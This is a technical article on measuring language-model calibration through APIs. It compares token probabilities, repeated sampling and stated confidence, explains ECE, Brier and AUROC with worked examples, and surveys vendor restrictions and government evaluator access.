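# Token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence: measuring language-model calibration with only API access

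## Three ways to read a model's confidence, and how calibration is scored

A language model's wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so anyone who relies on an answer wants a confidence with it, a number between 0% and 100% that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. *Calibration* is how closely those numbers match the share of answers that are right. If about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right, the model is calibrated at that level, and if only 55% are right, it is overconfident.

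Calibration matters to governments that use commercial models for intelligence and planning, because their documents already include probabilities. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive on US intelligence analysis, defines "likely" as 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. The U.S. Intelligence Community dates the latest approval of these standards to June 2023. If a paragraph drafted by a model includes a judgment marked "90% sure", the number falls in the "very likely" band, and readers will expect such judgments to be right about nine times in ten. The directive separates likelihood from an analyst's "confidence level", which concerns the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, and forbids combining the two in one sentence. A model's "90% sure" is closer to a likelihood because it includes no account of sources.

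A case CNN reported in September 2026 shows the stakes. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a US Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about a ship's manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the boarding. The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war" (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). A confidence figure beside the cargo identification would have helped only if low figures went with wrong answers on questions of that kind.

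In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents for all nine included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration results, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did. Evaluators therefore have to measure calibration themselves, often with only an API, the interface that accepts prompts and returns what the vendor chooses.

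### How a model produces text

A model writes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes all the text so far and computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. T is the *temperature*, which controls how random the draw is. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely token. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% when T is 1 have probabilities of about 84% and 16% when T is 0.5. When T is 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

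The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. APIs that provide token probabilities return them as logarithms, called *logprobs*.

### One question, three signals

An example question is "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" The right answer is Astana, which was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022. Almaty is a natural mistake because it was the capital until 1997. The figures that follow are illustrative.

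Suppose the model writes the name as two tokens, "Ast" and "ana", and gives the first a probability of 0.72 and the second 0.99. The product, 0.71, is the *token probability* of the answer. Reading it takes a single query. A longer answer multiplies more probabilities and so gets a lower product regardless of its quality, so we need a convention for handling length. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here would be 0.84. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the answer is one letter. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, read the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the answer position and rescale them to sum to 1.

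The evaluator can also put the question 20 times, in separate conversations, and count. If 16 replies are Astana, three are Almaty and one is Nur-Sultan, the *sampling consistency* of "Astana" is 16/20, or 80%. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, write it as

C = (1/M) × Σᵢ 1{answerᵢ = answer under test}

where M is the number of repeats and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nobody needs token probabilities for this, but the temperature has to be above zero, or the replies will agree for a trivial reason. Twenty replies cost roughly twenty times as much as one and still give a rough figure: an 80% share from 20 independent draws has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

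When replies are longer than a name, someone also has to decide whether two of them agree. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, had other language models score the similarity of each pair of replies, and averaged the scores. They also warn of the method's main weakness, which is that a model may give the same wrong answer every time and so have 100% consistency.

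The evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is. A prompt might request an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the model might reply "Astana. Confidence: 95." This is *stated confidence*, which most papers call "verbalized confidence". It works through any interface that returns text and uses a few extra tokens. The model generates the "95" as text, token by token, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the 0.71 above. Xiong and colleagues found that the models of 2023 mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

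Models also express confidence in words such as "probably", which are harder to score. When Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of confidence an English hedging phrase conveyed, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide. To deal with this vagueness, the intelligence directive fixes its bands in advance, while evaluators mostly ask for a number.

So the three signals can give a single answer confidences of 71% (or 84%), 80% and 95%, because they measure different things. To learn which signal to trust, an evaluator needs many questions with known answers. The stated confidence, the token probability and the verdict of right or wrong must also all refer to the same answer to the same question, which Kim and Kang call the alignment rule. A study breaks this rule if it uses the token probability of the official answer but the model's stated confidence in its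 own answer.

### Two properties and three scores

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Discrimination* is how well a confidence signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, even if the confidence values are too high or too low overall. Xiong and colleagues treat the two as separate tasks. The reader of a finished intelligence product needs calibration to know how often claims given 90% confidence turn out to be true. Discrimination matters more to a team that can check only 50 of 500 machine-written answers by hand and wants to choose the 50 most likely to be wrong.

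Three scores recur throughout the research. For each answer i, all three use only a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1 and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures calibration. The evaluator sorts the N answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group k, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers nₖ in the group:

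ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Hobelsberger and colleagues, like Kim and Kang, use ten bins of equal width. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that the result depends on the choice of bins, and that few papers justify theirs. The objection is right in principle, but the effect may be small. When Kim and Kang switched to other ways of estimating ECE, the measured gap between stated confidence and token probability changed by only 0.005 to 0.027.

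The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 in a journal of meteorology, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points out that ECE measures only calibration, while the Brier score worsens with either poor calibration or poor discrimination.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

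AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

A perfect ranking gives 1, and chance gives 0.5.

### A worked example with ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Signal A assigns 90% confidence to every answer. All ten fall into one group with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60, so ECE is 0.30. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The sum is 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.33. Every right answer ties with every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5.

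Signal B assigns 80% to six answers, of which five are right, and 30% to the other four, of which one is right. Accuracy in the 80% group is 0.83, a gap of 0.03. In the 30% group it is 0.25, a gap of 0.05. Weighting the gaps by 0.6 and 0.4 gives an ECE of 0.04. The squared differences between confidence and outcome add up to 1.60, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.16. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs, the two tie in eight, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (15 + 4)/24, or about 0.79.

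| Signal | Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on six (five right), 30% on four (one right) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Constant | 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B, inflated | 99% on the same six, 95% on the same four | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

B beats A on every score, so any one of them would show the difference. The other two rows show why one score is not enough. A signal that gives every answer 60% confidence has an ECE of zero because 60% of the answers are right, but it is useless for finding the errors. Checking B's four low-confidence answers catches three of the four mistakes, whereas the constant signal is no better than picking answers to check at random. The last row ranks the answers the same way as B, so its AUROC is the same, but three in four of the answers given 95% confidence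 are wrong.

The Brier score registers both kinds of failure, and it is possible to see how much each contributes. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. When answers are grouped by their confidence value, the split is

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(accuracyₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

where a is overall accuracy. The last term, uncertainty, is 0.24 for any signal on these ten answers. Signal A adds a calibration penalty of 0.09 and earns nothing back, hence 0.33. B has a penalty of only 0.002 and subtracts 0.082 for resolution, the extent to which its groups differ in accuracy. The constant signal has neither and stays at 0.24. A Brier score quoted alone does not reveal this split, so a middling value could come from a well-ranked but inflated signal or from a level-headed one that separates nothing.

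Signal A is less exaggerated than it looks. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, on grade-school arithmetic problems. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but 65.1% of its answers were right. ECE was 0.335 and AUROC was 0.548.

Two models can express confidence in the same way and still have different ECEs because one is more accurate. If both attach 90% to every answer, and one gets 60% right and the other 85%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.05. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) makes the general argument that when a model's confidence is fixed at q, above its accuracy a, its ECE is q − a. It also reports a correlation of −0.67 between calibration error and accuracy across mainstream model families and benchmark tasks. A newer model's ECE may therefore be lower only because the model is more accurate. Comparing several signals on one model's answers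 largely avoids this problem, since accuracy is the same for all of them.

ECE can also be misleading when the sample is small. If B had missed one of the five answers it got right at 80% confidence, its ECE would have been 0.10 instead of 0.04. Ten answers are far too few to judge a model, though they are enough to explain the arithmetic. Kim and Kang used between 734 and 1,155 questions for each pairing of model and dataset.

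### Access levels

The signals an evaluator can score depend on their access to the model. With *text only*, the evaluator can score stated confidence, and also sampling consistency if repeated requests can produce different replies. With *text and token probabilities*, the evaluator also receives logprobs. With *full weights*, as when running an open-weight model locally, the evaluator can read every token probability and the model's internal states. Each level includes the one before it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists reply text, word probabilities and hidden layers in the same order.

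Policy papers usually distinguish between black-box, grey-box and white-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) place both logprobs and control over sampling settings in the grey-box tier. Sampling consistency therefore falls between black-box and grey-box access, since counting replies requires only text but choosing the temperature requires control over sampling settings. Charnock and colleagues write that external evaluators often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this remains at the developer's discretion. API-only access can thus mean text alone or text with token probabilities, depending on the vendor and the model.

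## What vendors' interfaces return and what access governments have

Vendors decide which of the three signals an evaluator can use for each model. Developers used to be able to use settings in an API request to get logprobs, choose a temperature and request several replies at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now tell developers to leave out most of these settings when they call the newest models.

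### Token probabilities

Google has been the least consistent vendor in offering logprobs. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced them in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform for developers. Developers could get the logprob of each token in a reply, along with those of up to 20 alternatives. In Dong's example, the model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. The sample output gives "Neutral" a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of 97.9%, compared with 0.8% for "Positive" and 0.4% for "Negative". From the text alone, a developer could not tell this case from one where the model gave "Neutral" a probability of 40%.

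Dong suggests accepting a label automatically only if its probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%, and sending a case to a human when the top two logprobs are close. The post treats token probability as a direct measure of confidence and does not compare it with accuracy, so a developer who adopts the 90% threshold would still have to check how often the accepted labels are right.

Access then became erratic. In the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, users reported that on 24 October the Gemini API, Google's other route to the models, began rejecting requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash that had worked the day before. One user wrote that Google seemed to have removed the feature without announcing it, and another could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that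 Vertex AI had suddenly begun returning a similar error for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

J_Kvt asked Google in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing logprobs were a bug or a decision. The 2026 reply was that the behavior was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. It gave no reason and did not mention future models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one fits what users saw. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although another user had reported losing them for that model on Vertex AI. Google Cloud's list of settings to remove for Gemini 4 does not include logprobs, but an evaluator would have to send a request to find out whether the model returns them.

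Whether an OpenAI model returns logprobs depends on whether it reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove logprobs, temperature and top_p (a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens) unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so they offer no logprobs. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it, so an evaluator can read their token probabilities, but only with reasoning switched off, and the results may not carry over to the same models when they reason. As of October 2026, the guide did not cover GPT-6.2.

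Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for logprobs, and most unsupported fields cause no error. Someone who moves a test script from OpenAI to Anthropic may therefore not notice that the probabilities are missing, because the script will still finish and produce a results file.

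The evidence on Grok, the model family from SpaceXSI, is limited. Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* includes a sample reply from Grok 4.1 Fast in which the logprobs field is empty. But the sample request does not ask for logprobs, so the field might be empty even if the model can return them.

### Temperature and repeated replies

An evaluator who measures sampling consistency would ideally control how much the replies can vary, but Anthropic no longer allows this on Claude Opus 5. A request returns an error if it sets the temperature, top_p or top_k (a cap on the number of candidate tokens) to anything but its default value. For a newer model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to omit all three. Access through another company's cloud can also be restricted. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, which covers an earlier Fable model on Amazon's cloud, permits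 a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting, and a top_p of at least 0.99.

Google withdrew the same controls in stages. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the three settings but ignores them, so a script that sets the temperature to 0 still runs, but at whatever temperature Google has chosen. Google warned that later model generations would return an error, and Google Cloud tells developers who move to Gemini 4 to remove the settings.

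Google advises developers who want more repeatable replies to write explicit rules into the system instruction, a standing text placed before the conversation in the model's input. Such rules change the input and therefore the token probabilities, whereas temperature changes only how the software draws from those probabilities.

A fixed temperature need not greatly hamper measurements of sampling consistency. At a temperature of 1, the softmax leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the share of replies that agree estimates how probable that answer is under the model. Amazon's limits suggest that 1 is the default for Claude Fable 5. Gemini's replies are harder to interpret because Google says the model "manages its own sampling". An outsider cannot tell whether the sampling changed between two rounds of testing, and such a change could by itself shift the measured consistency. Evaluators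 also cannot repeat a test at several temperatures to see how much the result depends on the setting.

Sampling a model repeatedly now usually takes a separate request for each reply. OpenAI's format has a field, n, for the number of replies, but Anthropic's compatibility layer accepts only n = 1. Google Cloud tells developers to remove the equivalent field, candidate_count, if it is set above 1.

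For short questions, most of the cost comes from output tokens. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, and bills reasoning as output even when the customer cannot see it. If a reply takes 1,000 tokens including the reasoning, it costs 2.5 cents. A test of 1,000 questions would cost $25 with one reply per question and $500 with twenty.

Input makes up more of the cost when documents are long. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a 100,000-token file costs 80 cents to read once and $16 to read twenty times. With prompt caching, the vendor stores the processed file for a while and charges less to reuse it, in this case 2 cents per reading. Repeated sampling on long intelligence documents is therefore affordable if the evaluator sets up caching, although the output for twenty answers still costs twenty times as much as for one.

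### Hidden reasoning

A model's reasoning may contain doubts that its final answer leaves out, so an evaluator would like to read it. Vendors mostly summarize it, encrypt it or leave it out. Claude Opus 5 returns an empty reasoning field by default, but developers can request a summary. Anthropic's *migration guide* gives the same default for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Google's Japanese-language guide, *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking"), describes a similar arrangement, in which developers receive only the final output by default and can request summaries.

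OpenAI's API returns encrypted reasoning items, which a developer's software can send back in the next request but cannot read. SpaceXSI's *Model Capabilities* also describes encrypted reasoning for Grok. Summaries of the reasoning are more useful than encrypted text, but if a summary contains no hedging, an evaluator cannot know whether the original reasoning did.

Developers cannot switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 or Grok 4.5 to 4.7. They can only set the level of reasoning effort. The default level varies, sometimes between versions of one model. Gemini 4 Argon defaults to medium, while the variant that Google Cloud offers to approved cybersecurity users defaults to high. An evaluator who tested the variant at its default and applied the result to the ordinary model would overlook the difference in reasoning effort. It is safer to set the level explicitly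 and report it with the scores.

The table sets out the position by model. "Not stated" means that the vendor guides cited above do not settle the point.

| Model | Token probabilities | Temperature control | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | Encrypted |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | Encrypted |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | Default only | Summary on request |
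| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | Default only | Summary on request |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, but users report interruptions | Yes | Summary on request |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, according to a forum reply | Accepted but ignored | Summary on request |
| Gemini 4 | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Grok 4.5 to 4.7 | Not stated | Not stated | Encrypted |
| Open-weight models run locally | Yes | Yes | Yes |

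Vendors say little about why they withhold these things. Google says it removed temperature because the model's own sampling gives "optimal results". OpenAI and Anthropic list their restrictions as compatibility notes, without giving a reason. A common explanation is that vendors want to prevent copying, since token probabilities and full reasoning would help a competitor train an imitation. For logprobs this is still a guess, but it fits how Anthropic treats reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction", and its reasoning blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

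### What an evaluator can still measure

Stated confidence is available on every model in the table, and so is repeated sampling at the vendor's default settings. Token probabilities are still available on GPT-6 Sol and Luna when used without reasoning, on some older Gemini models for as long as Google returns them, and on open-weight models.

Even stated confidence has become a little harder to collect in a standard form. Evaluators could once prefill the model's reply, which means writing its opening themselves, for example "Confidence:", so that a number would naturally come next. Anthropic and Google now reject prefilling on recent models. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that force the model to call a particular tool, which was another way to make it fill in a form. The vendors recommend structured outputs instead, where the reply follows a template that could have separate fields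 for the answer and the confidence. Organizations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use structured outputs on Fable 5.2, so they have to check the format in their own code.

Old test scripts can also give wrong results without anyone noticing. Many cap the length of the reply because an answer such as "B, 80%" takes only a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning counts towards the cap, so a reply can end before any answer appears. If the script marks those replies as wrong, the model will look less accurate and more overconfident than it is.

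Refusals are a problem for tests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on Fable 5.2 that decline some requests, including some on biology, and a developer can opt to have another model, such as Claude Opus 5, answer those requests instead. If an evaluator uses that option, a single ECE could combine the confidence of two models. Otherwise, the refused questions drop out of the score, and they may well be the ones a defense agency cares about most.

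### Access for governments

US military staff get access to commercial models in large part through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal that opened in December 2025 with a government version of Gemini. A chat window returns only text. The Pentagon and the ODNI have requested an evaluation harness (software that automatically puts test questions to models) and need to know whether the interface behind the portal returns more than that.

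Vendors' public guides give little sign that government customers get more information than everyone else. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 through its own API and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and lists no separate government version. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a better test because Anthropic provides it only to organizations it has verified. It has the same sampling settings as Fable 5.2, and developers cannot switch off reasoning in either model. Verified organizations therefore get a different model but no extra information about each answer. Anthropic also retains data from both models for 30 days unless it expressly authorizes an exception, which is awkward for an agency that wants to keep its test questions secret.

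The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with five US developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after public release, but the announcement did not mention token probabilities or weights. The testing framework under Executive Order 14409 is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot use it to determine whether CAISI's testers get either. They may have logprobs for every model they examine or for none.

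The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release. Its December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its testers sometimes face fewer restrictions than customers do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off. Early access and weaker safeguards help testers find out what a model can do, but do not make its confidence easier to measure.

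Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had given US and UK government testers direct access to the scores from its safety classifiers, the separate systems that screen for harmful content. Those scores are not Claude's token probabilities, but this precedent shows that a vendor can share internal figures with a few government testers while withholding them from the public.

Some outside evaluators now have much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each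 works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The two arrangements could differ a lot in how useful they are for measuring calibration. Employee-like access at Anthropic should include token probabilities if ordinary staff can read them. At OpenAI, access to them depends on whether the assessor's agreed scope includes them. In both cases private organizations hold the access, so a government that wanted the figures would have to rely on what those organizations publish or negotiate its own terms.

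Open-weight models avoid this problem. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it ran from downloaded weights. The US government can therefore examine the confidence of a Chinese open-weight model in full detail, but there is no public record of a guarantee that it can get anything beyond text from the American models its own staff use.

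### The dispute over black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send prompts and read replies may miss failures that their prompts don't trigger, and cannot easily find the causes of those they do see. With the weights, auditors can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, study the model's internal states and test how further training changes its behavior. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information from outside the model, such as documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

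Developers' main objection is security, because weights are valuable and easy to copy, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need their own copy of the weights. A developer could let them run their methods remotely through a special interface, or on its own premises, and could bind them with contracts like those that cover auditors in other industries. This answers much of the objection, but attackers could still target a remote interface that exposes internal states.

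Calibration is an easier case than most in this dispute. Evaluators can score a model's stated confidence from its text alone. They need logprobs, but not weights, to find out whether the model's token probabilities would have been a better guide.

A vendor could therefore settle the question by enabling logprobs for a few vetted accounts. This would carry less risk of copying than a public feature, since the vendor would know who had the data and could limit the number of requests. OpenAI already returns logprobs to ordinary customers for GPT-6 Sol and Luna with reasoning off, so it evidently considers the risk tolerable for some models.

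## Theory: what each confidence signal measures

Calibration is about whether claims are true, but a language model's probabilities are about text. The three confidence signals therefore correspond to different quantities, which are easy to confuse. Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a particular string of words. Repeated sampling estimates how likely it is to give a particular answer in any words. Stated confidence is meant to report the chance that the answer is right, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it does.

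### Token probability

For a reply y of L tokens, the probability given the prompt x is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

and its logarithm is the sum of the logprobs. A 20-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 comes out at 0.36, and a 40-token sentence of the same kind at 0.13. The length-normalized form

p(y | x)^(1/L)

is the geometric mean that Kim and Kang use. It equals 0.95 for both sentences.

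Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that normalizing by length amounts to assuming that long replies are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes roughly true and sometimes false. Normalizing can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a sentence has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and a one-token name with a probability of 0.40. The product is 0.33, but the geometric mean is 0.95, which is high for a sentence whose key fact is in doubt.

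Both forms score a particular wording rather than the claim it expresses. Suppose an evaluator asks where Ukraine's government sits, and the model gives "Kyiv" a probability of 0.55, "The capital, Kyiv" 0.30, and "Kharkiv", the capital of Soviet Ukraine until 1934, 0.15. The model answers Kyiv 85% of the time, but the logprobs of a single Kyiv reply give only the probability of its wording, 55% or 30%. If the three probabilities were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the most likely reply would be "Kharkiv", even though the model would answer Kyiv 60% of the time.

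Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using the example of "computer" and "PC". The problem does not always change which answer ranks first. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), it cannot do so on a multiple-choice question if the total probability of all strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. With "Kyiv" and "Kharkiv" as the options, the outside probability is 0.30 and the gap is 0.40, so "Kyiv" ranks first regardless. That is enough for someone who only wants the model's choice, but calibration also depends on the probability itself, and 55% is far from 85%. Rescaling the two options to sum to 1 gives 79%, which is closer but still too low.

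Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem by listing the options in the prompt and having the model answer with a letter. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated in this format on a wide range of tests, but calibration became much worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above". Answering with a letter removes differences in wording, but the model then compares only the listed answers, and an analyst asking an open question, such as what a ship is carrying, has no list to give it.

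### Measuring claims instead of wordings

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own earlier answers. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) true and (B) false. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Because the verdict is a single token, the number of ways to phrase the answer no longer matters.

P(True) takes one extra query and the logprob of one token. If the API returns only text, an evaluator can ask the true-or-false question many times and count how often the model answers "true", which adds sampling error. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, with typical values near 50%, and that adding examples improved calibration considerably. Models also tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Showing a model five of its own answers before asking about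 one of them helped on short-answer questions, but less on tasks with long answers.

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures how much a model's replies differ in meaning. The evaluator samples several replies and groups those that mean the same thing. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgment. The probability of a group c is the sum over its wordings:

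p(c | x) = Σ p(y | x), over all y in c

Semantic entropy is then

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) × ln p(c | x)

Semantic entropy is zero when every reply has the same meaning and rises as the replies spread over more meanings. In the Kyiv example, the entropy is 0.97 over the three strings and 0.42 over the two meanings.

The original version of semantic entropy weights the samples by their token probabilities, so it needs logprobs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) added a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each group and needs only text, because GPT-4's API did not return probabilities at the time. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy over wordings. The discrete version performed about as well as the original,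 so evaluators using this method lose little performance when a vendor withdraws logprobs.

The grouping step can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the replies gave the launch of a television service as either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers and so counted an unimportant difference as uncertainty. An evaluator can use entropy to rank answers, and so compute AUROC, but cannot compare an entropy of 0.42 with accuracy to get an ECE, because entropy is not a percentage. Sampling consistency, the share of samples in the largest group, is a percentage.

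### Sampling consistency

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, write the probability of an answer a as a sum over all the texts that lead to it:

P(a | x) = Σ p(y | x), over all y that give the answer a

This sum covers too many possible texts to compute, but the share of samples that give the answer approaches it as the number of samples grows. Sampling consistency therefore estimates the model's own answer distribution. In the Kyiv example, the share approaches 85% if the replies are grouped correctly.

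With M independent samples, the standard error of the estimate is √(P(1 − P)/M). If 14 of 20 replies agree, the estimate is 0.70 and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10. The underlying probability could plausibly be between 0.5 and 0.9, a range that covers all of the US intelligence directive's "likely" band and most of its "very likely" band. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

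The agreement rate is also biased upward if the evaluator measures agreement with whichever answer turns out to be the most common. When a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one in 20 samples will have an average share of 59%, because random variation usually gives one answer more than half the samples.

An answer that never appears in the samples may still be fairly probable. If its probability is p, the chance of missing it 20 times in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.14. So after 20 identical replies, the probability that the next one will be different could still be nearly 14%. After ten, it could be 26%.

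Statisticians call the total probability of the unseen answers the *missing mass*. The classic way to estimate it, the Good–Turing method, divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples (McCabe and Huang, 2026, *SENECA*). For the earlier question about Kazakhstan, where 16 replies were Astana, three were Almaty and one was Nur-Sultan, the estimate is 1/20, or 5%. When all 20 replies agree, the estimate is zero, so the method offers no correction when a user is most likely to trust the answer.

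Unseen answers affect semantic entropy too. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared discrete semantic entropy from ten samples with a reference value calculated from 100 samples and their token probabilities. The ten-sample estimate was too low on average. A correction for unseen meanings reduced the mean squared error for Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions from 1.68 to 0.80. The correction uses only the sampled text and a small model that compares replies, so it works through any API.

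### What temperature changes

Sampling consistency also depends on the temperature. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30%, raising the temperature to 2 would cut the first token's expected share of the samples to 60%. In longer replies the temperature acts on every token, so no simple formula converts the consistency at one setting into the consistency at another. A top_p limit can also keep a rare answer from ever appearing.

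In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a model with eight billion parameters 296 forecasting questions, asking each one ten times at each of ten temperatures. Agreement among the answers fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0. Up to a temperature of about 1.6, accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. Agreement was therefore almost 30 points higher than accuracy at 0.2, but the size of that gap depended largely on the temperature the experimenters chose.

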